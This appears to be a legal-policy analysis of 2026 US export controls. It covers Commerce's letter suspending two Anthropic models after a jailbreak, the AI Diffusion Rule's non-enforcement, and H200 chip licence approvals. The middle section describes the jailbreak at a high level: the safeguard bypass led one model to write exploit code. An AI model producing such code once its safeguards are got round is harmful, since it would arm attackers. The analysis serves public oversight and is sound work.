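Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, and Just Security both correctly expected the order to be an is-informed letter under the EAR. This was fairly easy to guess because press reports had already named Commerce as the sender, BIS had been sending such letters to chip companies for years, and few other instruments could have taken effect the same evening.

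The order's legal basis was harder to infer before the letter leaked. Just Security described the power as one over activities that may involve weapons of mass destruction, while Rozenshtein did not name a paragraph. The letter cited § 744.22(b), the counterpart of the chip provision that covers military-intelligence uses and users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Harvard Law Review called this an odd choice because the letter covered foreign nationals of every country and did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models would serve.

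Anthropic had announced the order's worldwide reach on the first evening, but commentators were surprised that Commerce had attached it to a provision about a short list of countries. Mayer Brown thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but knew of no precedent for using that worry to require a licence for every foreign person. A defender of the letter could answer that a Chinese intelligence service can open an account through a front company anywhere, but that is true of almost any powerful software sold online, and § 744.22(b) gives BIS power over specific exports.

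The letter also cites 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), a part of ECRA that allows "interim controls" on emerging technologies essential to national security. Neither early reading had mentioned this provision. Commerce may have added it because § 744.22 fit a worldwide order so poorly, but citing it also brought in its own interagency and public-notice process. Kessler told Congress in July that nobody had done an interagency review of the Anthropic letter, and S&P Global reports that he relied on the looser procedure for is-informed letters. That explanation does not cover the use of § 4817(b)(1).

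Anthropic's summary was about as accurate as Nvidia's filings had been. The company was right about the models covered, the order's reach and the inclusion of its employees. It was also right that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, since Lutnick named a category of risk without describing any facts. But Anthropic wrote that it had to suspend access, whereas Lutnick had told it to apply for "an individually-validated license" before any export. The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, which carries Bloomberg's story, reports that he also explained how to apply and threatened civil and criminal penalties. Commerce had therefore formally imposed a licence requirement, but Rozenshtein, who had only Anthropic's wording, analysed it as a blanket ban. The difference had little practical effect that evening, because Anthropic could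 not have obtained licences for its foreign users before the requirement took effect.

Rozenshtein had also set out three things the government might be controlling: the model's weights (the billions of numbers that make it up), dangerous outputs such as attack code, or any use of the running model. He thought the government clearly meant to control the outputs. The letter names the two models but does not mention outputs. The sentence imposing the requirement uses the terms export, re-export and transfer, so a reader could still wonder whether an ordinary chat session counted.

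Lutnick's next letter largely settled whether Commerce counted access to the model as an export. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) quotes him as allowing trusted partners "to access" Mythos 5 and then dropping the licence requirement for exports to those partners. If the partners needed that exemption to use the model, Commerce must have been treating access as an export.

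### Is using a model an export?

Under the EAR, a company exports something when it sends or takes it out of the country. Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States also counts as an export to that person's home country, called a "deemed export". Either way, something has to pass to the recipient. A person who uses Fable 5 sends a question and gets an answer, while the weights stay on the provider's servers. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, describes what crosses the border as access to a capability, not possession of a technology.

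The case against Commerce relies mostly on BIS's own earlier statements. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that potential access to technology is not a release, because nothing has been revealed, and that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release. Harvard Law Review applies this reasoning to AI models and finds it a considerable stretch to call a chatbot's reply a release of the model. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS also told companies that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown notes that companies have relied widely on those opinions and that BIS still had them on its website when the letter went out.

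In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled technology. The bill suggests that the House, like BIS in its own opinions, read existing law as not giving the agency that power. It does not prove that BIS lacked the power, because legislators sometimes pass a law only to remove a doubt.

The government's best argument is that a model's outputs can be controlled exports. The EAR define technology broadly, as information required to develop, produce or use a controlled item. If someone abroad asks a model for a working cyber weapon and gets one, controlled information may well have left the country, even if the weights did not. Rozenshtein found this arguable. It would not obviously justify cutting off the whole model, since most answers have nothing to do with weapons. To justify that, Commerce would have to show that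 Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop the dangerous answers, so the legal question depends on how serious the jailbreak was.

But Commerce did not make this argument in the letter or say which controlled items the models' answers would help anyone build. Harvard Law Review adds that answers nobody has yet asked for are at most "potential access", which BIS had said is not a release.

Commerce could also point to distillation, in which a rival puts a huge number of questions to a model and trains its own model on the replies. Anthropic has itself complained that Chinese laboratories do this. A successful distiller gets much of what makes the model valuable without seeing the weights, so treating large-scale access as a transfer makes some sense. But the EAR treat a similar case differently. They leave object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, out of the deemed-export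 rule, even though engineers can sometimes work back from it to the source code that a programmer wrote.

Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, makes the practical case for the government. If officials thought a jailbreak could give foreigners dangerous hacking abilities, the cautious course was to stop access at once and argue about the technical merits later. That is a good reason to act quickly, but it does not show that the access was an export.

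Commerce had a stronger case for applying the order to Anthropic's foreign employees, because giving someone the weights themselves is probably a release of technology. But Rozenshtein pointed out that some of those employees may have been the best people to fix the safeguards, and on 26 June Commerce exempted them from the requirement for Mythos 5.

Anthropic had a possible defence of its own. The EAR do not cover software that its maker has already distributed widely, and Harvard Law Review suggested that Fable 5 might qualify. This defence is hard to reconcile with the company's better argument, that using Fable 5 does not transfer the model to anyone. If that is right, Anthropic had sold access widely but had hardly distributed the model at all.

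The published rules support the critics' position on ordinary users. If BIS wants to control remote access, the safest course is for Congress to finish passing the bill.

### Two accounts of the jailbreak

Both sides agree that the dispute began when Amazon researchers found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards and the government heard about it. Amazon is an investor in Anthropic and one of its computing suppliers.

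David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, publicly gave the government's version. By Rozenshtein's account, Sacks said that a credible partner of both the government and Anthropic had shown that the bypass made a cyber weapon operable. He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company refused because it put its consumer product ahead of safety. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that a senior White House official told Politico export controls were a last resort after hours of "begging" the company to cooperate. Kessler later told the House that the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He would not say whether Amazon's chief executive had called the White House. When a member asked whether BIS had done the analysis, he pointed to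 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce office that tests advanced models.

Anthropic said in its 12 June statement that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. It said the flaws found this way were minor, already known, and detectable by other public models. It also said it had spent weeks before the launch testing the safeguards with the US government and others. A person close to Anthropic told Freifeld that the government had approved the release. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts backed the company in an open letter on 14 June, while the Commerce letter was still secret.

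Two weeks later, Anthropic acknowledged that in one case Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw, which it had not mentioned on 12 June. It said that every model it tested could write the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, and that several less capable models found the same flaws. Anthropic had also trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases but blocks harmless programming requests more often. It reported that CAISI had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

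If CAISI did say that about the old safeguards, its statement is hard to reconcile with an emergency. But only Anthropic has reported the statement, and an evaluator can think highly of safeguards and still worry about one weakness in them. The model comparison is better evidence because other people can repeat it. The government has not published its own comparison or any other technical evidence.

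Even agreed test results might not have settled the argument. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) distinguishes two standards that officials might apply. Under an incremental-risk standard, they ask whether a model gives an adversary something it could not get elsewhere. Under a capability-based standard, they act whenever a model has a sensitive ability, even if other models have it too. Commerce did not say which standard it was using. Anthropic's comparison is a strong answer under the incremental-risk standard but almost irrelevant under the capability-based one. There is a real argument for the capability-based standard, because nobody can take back an ability once it has spread. Applied consistently, however, it would also have covered the other models that produced the same code.

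The jailbreak also doesn't explain why the letter covered Mythos 5. A way around Fable 5's safeguards adds little to the risk from a version that already had fewer of them and went only to chosen partners. Commerce may have listed both because they are the same underlying model. Or officials may have been worried about China. Hoefer mentions a report, from a single source, that a China-linked group had got access to Mythos, though Anthropic said nobody in government had raised this with it. Semafor had separately reported American concern about partners with close Chinese ties, apparently including a South Korean telecoms company. That worry would fit the military-intelligence provision much better than the jailbreak does. But Commerce released Mythos 5 to trusted partners four days before it released Fable 5, as one would expect if its main concern was a flaw in the public product. The letter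 is consistent with either motive, or both.

### Twelve questions from Congress

The four House members, two from each party, based their understanding of the letter on "publicly available accounts and discussions with relevant experts" (Office of Representative Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Two days after Bloomberg published the letter, they were still asking Commerce to confirm which provision it had used. They asked for a reply by 26 June and offered to hold a classified meeting if necessary.

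| What the lawmakers asked | What was public by early August 2026 |
|---|---|
| 1. Was this an is-informed notice under § 744.22(b), and what else did Commerce rely on? | The leaked letter cites § 744.22(b) and 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1) |
| 2. Did Commerce follow the interagency and public-notice process for emerging technologies? | Kessler said there was no interagency review and no need for one |
| 3. What facts showed a risk of military-intelligence use? | No official explanation |
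| 4. Which tests supported the decision, and who took part in them? | Kessler pointed to CAISI, and Anthropic to an Amazon report; the government released no results |
| 5. Could other models do the same, and did Commerce judge them by the same standard? | Only Anthropic's comparison |
| 6. When, and through what channel, did officials first raise their concern? | On 12 June, according to a person close to Anthropic |
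| 7. Did they first ask for a voluntary fix, with evidence and time to respond? | Sacks said that Anthropic refused one; Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence |
| 8–10. What would make Commerce rescind the requirement, restore public access or grant a licence, and how soon? | No criteria or timetable; Lutnick cited safeguards and commitments when he lifted the controls |
| 11. Who decides whether access can return? | Lutnick announced the decisions; who else had a say is unknown |
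| 12. Will other developers get such letters, or will there be a general rule? | Kessler expected more rules on model releases, without giving details |

Questions 5 and 12 bear on why Commerce singled out one company. Just Security noted speculation that the administration was targeting Anthropic. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk earlier in the year after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order, which did not ease the suspicion. An innocent explanation is also possible, since the Amazon report was about Anthropic's model, and Anthropic itself describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws. The lawmakers asked for comparable tests of rival models, which would help to separate the two explanations.

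The letters that ended the episode did not supply the missing criteria. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards" were in place for certain partners to use Mythos 5. He listed the partners in an annex, and Semafor put their number at more than 100. He cited "significant progress" in the talks and left out Fable 5. On the same day, OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request.

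The letter of 30 June names three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for releasing models, and to report malicious activity. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that Commerce kept the right to reimpose the requirement if circumstances change or if Anthropic breaks its commitments, without defining either condition. The law firm had represented the customer that sued, so it had a reason to stress these gaps, but they are plain from the passages it quotes. Anthropic's own, longer description of its promises includes early government access to some future models, but another developer could not tell from it which promises Commerce had insisted on.

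On 3 August, nearly seven weeks after the leaked text became public, five senators were still asking for much the same information. In a letter released by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), they asked about the legal authority for such restrictions, the standard of risk, and the criteria for imposing, narrowing or lifting them. They also asked how officials would tell an isolated jailbreak from a flaw that a company can fix, and both from a capability too dangerous to allow.

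### The lawsuit

A court might have forced some answers. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers, had built its platform on Anthropic's models. Some of its developers were Canadians working from Canada, so the order applied to them directly. In *Legion LegalTech v. United States*, filed in the federal court in Washington, the company asked a judge to strike down the order and said it would seek an injunction in the meantime. Anthropic was not a party to the suit. Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", because a company that falls behind during a suspension may never catch up.

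Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under ECRA and that using a model remotely is not a release of technology. It also argued that Fable 5 and its answers are "informational materials", which Congress has protected from control under a separate emergency-powers law. Commerce did not cite that law in its letter, so this argument probably mattered less than the one about release.

Legion dropped the suit after only a few weeks, once access had returned and there was no longer an order to block, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The judge never ruled on whether using a model is an export, and the government never had to defend its reading or its evidence in court.

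## Rules that stay in force but are announced as unenforced

BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. Four months later it announced that it would not enforce the rule, but it left the text in the regulations for another eighteen months. Exporters could read the full rule but still could not be sure which parts BIS was applying.

### What the rule changed

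Before BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, a company needed a licence to send the most powerful AI chips to China, most of the Middle East and some other countries, or to Chinese-owned companies anywhere. The rule extended this requirement to the whole world but exempted much of the trade. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, BIS sorted countries into tiers, with 18 in the top one, and limited how many chips some approved data-centre operators could receive in each country. A customer could also receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence. The White House put that at roughly 1,700 advanced chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster*. The rule also added a control on the weights of the most advanced AI models. It took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies had until 15 May, 120 days after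 publication, to comply with most of it.

A little-noticed piece of redrafting later caused most of the trouble. In October 2023, BIS had closed an obvious loophole in the China controls that let Chinese companies buy chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* summarises the change as requiring a licence for sales to any company, anywhere, with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, which includes China. BIS put this requirement in § 744.23(a)(3) of the EAR. The Diffusion Rule's worldwide requirement also covered Chinese subsidiaries, so BIS moved the part about the most powerful chips into the new worldwide provision, § 742.6, and left the part about less powerful controlled chips in § 744.23(a)(3).

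| Period | Licence requirement for selling the most powerful chips to Chinese subsidiaries abroad | The same for less powerful controlled chips |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 to January 2025 | § 744.23(a)(3) | § 744.23(a)(3) |
| January to May 2025 | § 742.6, as the Diffusion Rule rewrote it | § 744.23(a)(3) |
| May 2025 to 31 May 2026 | § 742.6, but officials later disagreed about whether it still applied | § 744.23(a)(3) |

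### The press release

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS issued the press release *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). It reported that Kessler had instructed enforcement officials not to enforce the rule. BIS also said it planned to publish a regulation "formalizing the rescission" and would issue a replacement, but it gave no dates.

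Commerce used the word "announced" for the rescission in the web version of its press release, but "initiated" in the PDF. The difference matters because BIS cannot rescind a regulation by press release. Commerce later told GAO that it had only started the process, and that the rule would remain in the Code of Federal Regulations until BIS finished.

Rescinding the Diffusion Rule has taken much longer than the press release implied. BIS sent a final rule to the White House's regulatory office on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it in mid-March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). BIS had said in the government's published agenda that it intended to rescind "portions" of the Diffusion Rule, but it did not identify them.

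Suppose that in late 2025 a server manufacturer received an order for Nvidia's Blackwell chips, then among the most advanced, from a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia. The Diffusion Rule had rewritten the paragraph that required a licence for the sale. Kessler had told his officials not to enforce the Diffusion Rule, so the manufacturer could conclude that it was free to ship.

But a company could also have noticed that BIS had complained of "new" requirements due to start on 15 May, whereas the requirement for Chinese subsidiaries was already eighteen months old. Mondaq's alert likewise stated at the time that BIS had announced no change to the older controls on Chinese-owned companies worldwide. Under the permissive reading, the subsidiary would need a licence for weaker chips but not for the strongest ones, which BIS seems unlikely to have intended. Still, Kessler's instruction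 named the whole rule and made no exception, so a company that took it literally was not being unreasonable.

A proper repeal could have avoided the problem by restoring the 2023 wording. Saif Khan, who worked on technology at the White House under Biden, made a similar point when the dispute became public. *美潛在管制漏洞 中企或合法取得輝達Blackwell晶片*, a Taiwanese summary by 魏 of Bloomberg reporting, quotes him as blaming the failure to enforce the rule rather than its repeal.

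### A gap that BIS says never existed

In late May 2026, an unsigned paper about the problem circulated in Washington. Freifeld and Potkin of Reuters saw a copy, dated Friday 29 May, which warned that "the floodgates have quietly opened". On Sunday 31 May, BIS posted a one-page notice, *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). The timing suggests that the paper prompted the notice, although BIS mentioned only that it had recently received questions.

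BIS answered that it was still enforcing the 2023 requirement for Chinese-owned companies outside China. It said its non-enforcement policy for § 742.6 applied only where the chips were not for such companies. A BIS spokesperson told Reuters that the requirements had "been in place since 2023".

That history is accurate, as the summaries from 2023 and May 2025 confirm, but it does not settle the dispute, because the entire Diffusion Rule was also in place on paper while BIS declined to enforce it. Exporters needed to know whether Kessler's instruction covered this paragraph, and BIS published nothing that drew the distinction until a year after he gave it.

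Officials inside the administration also disagreed. Bloomberg's *Trump officials worry US loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwell chips* (2026) describes a week of argument over what the government's China technology policy had been for the past year. According to the version of the story in The Edge Singapore, at least some officials believed that BIS's decisions in May 2025 had made such shipments legal until the Sunday notice. A BIS official said there was no loophole and that unlicensed sales to Chinese companies had been violations all along. All the officials were anonymous, and the one from BIS had an obvious reason to deny that the agency had accidentally opened the market. But the disagreement is good evidence that the instruction was unclear. If people with access to BIS's internal explanations read it in opposite ways, an exporter with only the press release could hardly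 have understood it better.

Lawyers mostly accepted BIS's account of the law but acknowledged the confusion. Trade lawyers told Liu (2026), in *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*, that the notice was more a clarification than a new restriction, while China's commerce ministry accused the United States of abusing export controls. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* warned clients that BIS could now penalise such sales under strict liability, without having to prove that the seller knew it was doing wrong.

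The notice did not address a related problem. The Diffusion Rule had required TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, and other chip manufacturers to check more carefully that they were not making high-end AI chips for Chinese front companies. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, said on social media that non-enforcement had lifted this duty too.

### What companies may have sold

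Freifeld and Potkin wrote that nobody knew how many chips had gone to Chinese subsidiaries during the year, but they quoted an estimate of "hundreds of thousands" from one chip-industry source with deep knowledge of the supply chain. The estimate is weak evidence because the source was anonymous and their report gives neither a method nor a breakdown by manufacturer or country. It is also unclear whether the source counted only chips that the subsidiaries bought or also chips they rented from foreign data centres, a practice most companies then thought was legal. McGuire said Chinese companies had "very likely" been buying at scale, but he gave no figures. Several days later, Bloomberg still found it unclear whether any such sales had taken place.

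In *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026), FDD, a Washington research institute that favours stricter controls, concluded from BIS's notice that American companies had probably sold chips to Chinese ones. It pointed out that the notice told data-centre operators they need not stop using or servicing chips they already had.

That concession has a simpler explanation. General Prohibition 10 of the EAR bars people from using, storing, disposing of or servicing an item when they know it was exported illegally. Once BIS declared that the requirement had never lapsed, any operator with a chip from an unlicensed sale risked breaking this prohibition by continuing to run it. BIS listed nearly the same activities in its concession. A careful lawyer would have added the concession however many such chips there were, even if there were none.

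FDD also cited a surge in orders from Southeast Asia. But Chinese companies were renting computing power there too, and data centres built to serve them would have produced the same surge.

The best evidence against very large direct sales came from Nvidia. A company official told Reuters that the notice changed nothing for Nvidia, because Commerce had already "clearly imposed" a licence requirement on it in a letter. If Nvidia obeyed the letter, its refusal to sell Blackwell chips to Chinese subsidiaries without a licence did not show what a company without a letter had to do. An outsider who did not know about the letter would have seen the largest chip designer refusing these sales and would naturally have concluded that the published rule still applied.

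Nvidia did not say when it received the letter. If BIS sent it after May 2025, that would suggest BIS doubted that the published rule was enough. But Nvidia may have meant the H20 letter of April 2025, which, by the company's summary, was broad enough to cover a sale of Blackwell chips to a Malaysian subsidiary. In that case, BIS wrote the letter before the press release, so the letter would not show how the agency understood its own non-enforcement policy. AMD, which disclosed a similar requirement in April 2025, probably had the same duty for at least some of its chips, but it did not immediately respond to Reuters.

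Server makers, which buy Nvidia's chips and sell servers containing them, had the most opportunity to use a gap. Bloomberg's sources were worried about companies such as Alibaba buying these servers outside China. Nvidia's letter did not bind server makers, and outsiders cannot tell whether any of them had a letter of its own. In June, BIS published *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026), which answers a single question, confirming that the notice covered servers and other products containing the chips.

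### GAO's ruling on the announcement

Nineteen days before the weekend notice, GAO had answered Senator Elizabeth Warren's question about whether the press release counted as a rule under the Congressional Review Act. Under that 1996 law, an agency must send each new rule to both houses of Congress and to the head of GAO before the rule can take effect. Congress then has 60 days to use a fast procedure to strike the rule down. BIS's exemption from the Administrative Procedure Act does not extend to the Congressional Review Act, which borrows the older act's definition of a rule.

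That definition covers an agency statement that applies to the future and sets out law, policy or the agency's own procedures. GAO found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the announcement met every part of the definition because Commerce issued it, it applied to all exporters from then on, and it changed policy.

Commerce objected that nothing was final, because the press release only began the repeal process and told the public how BIS meant to use its discretion. GAO agreed about the repeal. Commerce had not taken the steps needed to rescind the rule, so Congress had no repeal to review yet. But GAO treated the order not to enforce the rule as a separate, final decision, because BIS had not asked for comments or issued a draft, and its officials were already acting on the instruction. Commerce had relied on a test that courts use to decide when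 a private party may sue, but GAO considered that test irrelevant to Congress's right to review rules.

GAO decided that the act's exception for procedural rules did not apply. The exception covers procedural rules that do not substantially affect the rights or duties of outsiders. An instruction to enforcement staff looks procedural, but GAO found that this one went well beyond procedure because it suspended licensing, reporting and other duties for every company the rule covered. Commerce had weakened its case by telling GAO that non-enforcement would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties".

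GAO then had to explain why it had exempted other enforcement policies. In 2018 it had exempted a Justice Department order to prosecute all illegal border crossings, because immigration law already made the crossings illegal and the department was only redirecting its prosecutors. It had also exempted the Department of Homeland Security's decision to stop returning certain migrants to Mexico while their cases were pending, because that decision restored officials' discretion to decide case by case. It had exempted a twelve-month period in which the Education Department did not penalise student borrowers for missing payments, because the payments remained due and interest kept accruing.

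Commerce could reply that the Diffusion Rule remained legally in force, just as the student debts did. GAO's answer was that BIS was acting as if the rule had already been rescinded for everyone. The difference is partly a matter of degree, but GAO has the better argument, because borrowers who skipped a payment still owed the money, while BIS had given exporters no reason to think they would ever have to apply for the licences they skipped.

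GAO's distinction leaves BIS a lot of freedom. The agency can still decline to pursue a particular exporter, or put smuggling cases ahead of paperwork errors, without telling Congress. It could probably also have avoided the ruling by saying nothing in May 2025 and bringing no cases, since there would have been no announcement to review. That would have been worse for exporters, who at least learned from the press release that a policy existed. Is-informed letters are probably exempt, because the act excludes rules that concern a named company and its particular circumstances.

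The ruling also had little immediate effect, because GAO cannot cancel a policy or make an agency submit one. Warren had the decision printed in the Congressional Record (2026) on 18 May, but the law firm Pillsbury noted that BIS had not sent the press release to Congress and had not said whether it would. Congress would have needed the President's signature or enough votes to override his veto to overturn the policy. Pillsbury advised exporters to keep checking their sales against the Diffusion Rule, because it was still the law and BIS has five years to bring a case.

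The decision also bears on the dispute over subsidiaries, although GAO was not asked about it. GAO called the non-enforcement policy "categorical" and cited § 742.6(a)(6)(iii)(A) among the provisions whose requirements BIS had suspended. BIS would soon describe this same paragraph as still in force for Chinese-owned companies. When GAO wrote the decision, it had Commerce's written explanation of the policy, dated 30 January 2026. If Commerce had explained that part of the paragraph still applied, GAO would probably have mentioned it. This is modest evidence that, in its dealings with outsiders, Commerce was not yet making the distinction that BIS drew in May.

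### The formal rescission

BIS finally removed most of the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026, in an interim rule that also restricts renting chips to Chinese companies and adds licence requirements for five countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that BIS deleted the control on model weights and several licence exceptions. BIS kept an exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of its controls over advanced chips made abroad with American technology. Because these parts of the rule survived, the press release was wrong about the outcome as well as the timing.

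According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, BIS wrote in the new rule that the Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced". That is consistent with the May notice only if the requirement for Chinese subsidiaries still counts as the 2023 rule, even though the Diffusion Rule rewrote the paragraph that contained it.

BIS also said that the 2023 requirement had always applied to chips exported for a data centre whose main remote user is a Chinese company. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to the EAR. BIS nevertheless told companies that had broken the requirement, as BIS now reads it, to report themselves. BIS has until early 2031 to bring a case over a chip sold to a Chinese subsidiary in early 2026, and the seller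 would have to rely mainly on a press release in its defence.

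## Licence approvals, hidden conditions and actual shipments

Even when a rule is enforced as written, outsiders cannot tell from its text which sales BIS will allow. BIS publishes its licence review policies, but the confidentiality clause covers the applications and the decisions on them. In January 2026, BIS adopted a new policy for the Nvidia H200 and AMD MI325X. At first, the public could learn how officials were applying it only from leaks and testimony. In November, a congressional committee published some of the licensing records.

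### What an exporter has to show

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that approved customers in China could buy the H200. Five weeks later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) announced case-by-case review for the H200, the MI325X and similar chips.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) limited the new policy to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second that are shipped from the United States to users in China or Macau. It kept the presumption of denial for chips shipped from a third country and for Chinese companies' data centres outside China and Macau. Chips made abroad therefore have to pass through the United States to qualify. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* reports that the government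 charges a 25 percent tariff on H200s that enter the country on their way to China. Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* describes the 25 percent as a condition in BIS's rule, but the rule does not mention it.

| Subject | What the applicant must supply | What BIS has left open |
|---|---|---|
| American supply | Data showing that the exports will not delay any American order, allowing for "normal lead times" | How long a normal lead time is |
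| Volume | Evidence that exports of the chip to China and Macau are at most half of its American sales, measured in TPP | The American sales figure, which is in the application |
| Military use | Confirmation that neither the buyer nor its remote users are military users, as the EAR define them | How BIS checks this |
| Remote access | The buyer's screening procedures and a list of its cloud customers from eight places, including China and Russia | How thorough the screening must be |
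| Physical security | A description of the buyer's arrangements | Any minimum standard |
| Testing | A certificate from an independent American laboratory, which may test a sample from each batch | Which laboratories BIS accepts |

An exporter that supplies all of this gets only a case-by-case review, and BIS can still refuse the sale.

In its summary of the rule, BIS wrote that the United States must have "sufficient supply" of the chip and that the buyer must have "sufficient security procedures". The detailed text sets out what the supply test involves, though under a generous view of normal lead times, a long wait might not count as a delay. It gives almost no detail on the security test, since the applicant only has to describe the buyer's arrangements. What counts as sufficient security depends on which descriptions BIS has accepted and rejected, and those are confidential.

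The volume limit is numerical, but outsiders cannot calculate the actual ceiling without the exporters' American sales figures. An exporter that has sold a million H200s to American customers can send at most 500,000 to China. Companies eventually asked to send about 3.4 million chips, so BIS could have approved all of them only if the sellers had shown American sales of about 6.9 million.

BIS also left unclear whether the policy covers newer chips. Its summary restricts the policy to chips already on sale in the United States when it published the rule, but the amended regulations do not repeat that restriction. The maker of a later chip that stays under both performance limits would have to ask BIS whether the restriction applies.

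### The records of 19 November

The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026) announced the release and called it the most detailed disclosure in ECRA's history. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports that committee members voted for the release that day.

The figures come from a summary BIS prepared on 11 May 2026, according to J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026). Between December 2025 and May 2026, companies applied to send 3,444,160 of the chips to China. BIS approved 879,868, across 21 applications. Mathur's *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* lists several of the approvals by seller, and the committee gave totals for four buyers.

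| Buyer, including subsidiaries | From Nvidia | From AMD | Total approved | When the Pentagon listed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 75,000 | 75,000 | 150,000 | January 2025 |
| ByteDance | 75,000 | 75,000 | 150,000 | Not among the four listed firms the committee named |
| DiDi | 24,780 | 75,000 | 99,780 | Not among the four |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | None | 75,000 | June 2026 |
| Baidu | Split not reported | Split not reported | 43,000 | June 2026 |
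| BYD | Split not reported | Split not reported | 4,000 | June 2026 |
| Remainder, by subtraction | – | – | 358,088 | – |

The last column refers to a Defense Department list of companies it alleges have links to China's military. Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD together received approval for 272,000 chips, or 31 percent of the total. Chris McGuire, the former State Department official, called it "astonishing" that more than 30 percent of the chips sent to China went to such companies, according to Inquisitr. He questioned whether Commerce had done any serious security review.

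McGuire's figure counts approvals, not shipments, and the dates weaken his criticism. Business Today reports that the Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu and BYD to the list in February 2026, quickly withdrew the listing, and restored it in June. BIS had approved all the licences in its summary by 11 May, when Tencent, whose share was 17 percent, was the only one of the four companies on the list. Still, the withdrawn listing had given BIS warning about the other three, and the Pentagon takes part in licence reviews. None of the press accounts reports how the Pentagon voted on these applications.

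Being on the Pentagon's list does not by itself rule out a licence under the January policy. BIS asks applicants whether a buyer is a "military end user" as the EAR define the term, and does not mention the list. BIS could therefore approve chip exports to a company that the Pentagon had publicly linked to the Chinese military without breaking its own rule.

The committee also objected to companies that Nvidia's applications named as intermediaries. J News Network identifies them as Maginfra, New Matrix Information Technologies and Aivres Systems, and reports that the committee cited public concerns about diversion. Mast, the committee's chairman, called Maginfra and New Matrix "fake companies" and said it would be a tremendous concern *if* BIS had approved sales to them.

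Reporters had already answered Mast's question, if their sources were right. In July, Reuters' *ZTE among Chinese firms licensed to purchase Nvidia's H200 chips* named Maginfra as an approved buyer, based on documents and two sources. According to Times of AI's *NYT* (2026), the New York Times found that Commerce had cleared a Beijing firm, New Matrix, to assemble H200 servers, and that the firm had an empty office and ties to a blacklisted company. An empty office is a warning sign but does not prove smuggling. Neither Maginfra nor New Matrix replied to CNBC's questions.

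The January rule may have made such intermediaries easy to overlook. BIS requires a description of physical security at the "ultimate consignee", the place where the chips end up. A company that only assembles servers on the way there is not the ultimate consignee, so the applicant can meet this requirement without describing the assembler's premises. BIS may still have asked about those premises or attached a condition to the licence.

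The committee found that every Nvidia and AMD application listed the risk of diversion as "low". Because the rating was always the same, it could not help officials tell reliable buyers from front companies.

According to Goel's *Trump admin cleared over 879k AI chip sales to Chinese firms*, Commerce replied that its January rule imposes significant additional security requirements. A BIS spokesperson told CNBC that several agencies consult on each decision and that Congress had received details of both approvals and denials. Nvidia said the approvals came after more than half a year of review, with "strict conditions and limited volumes". It said its limited shipments were legal and that it had since stopped shipping H200s to China. AMD said it complies with the law.

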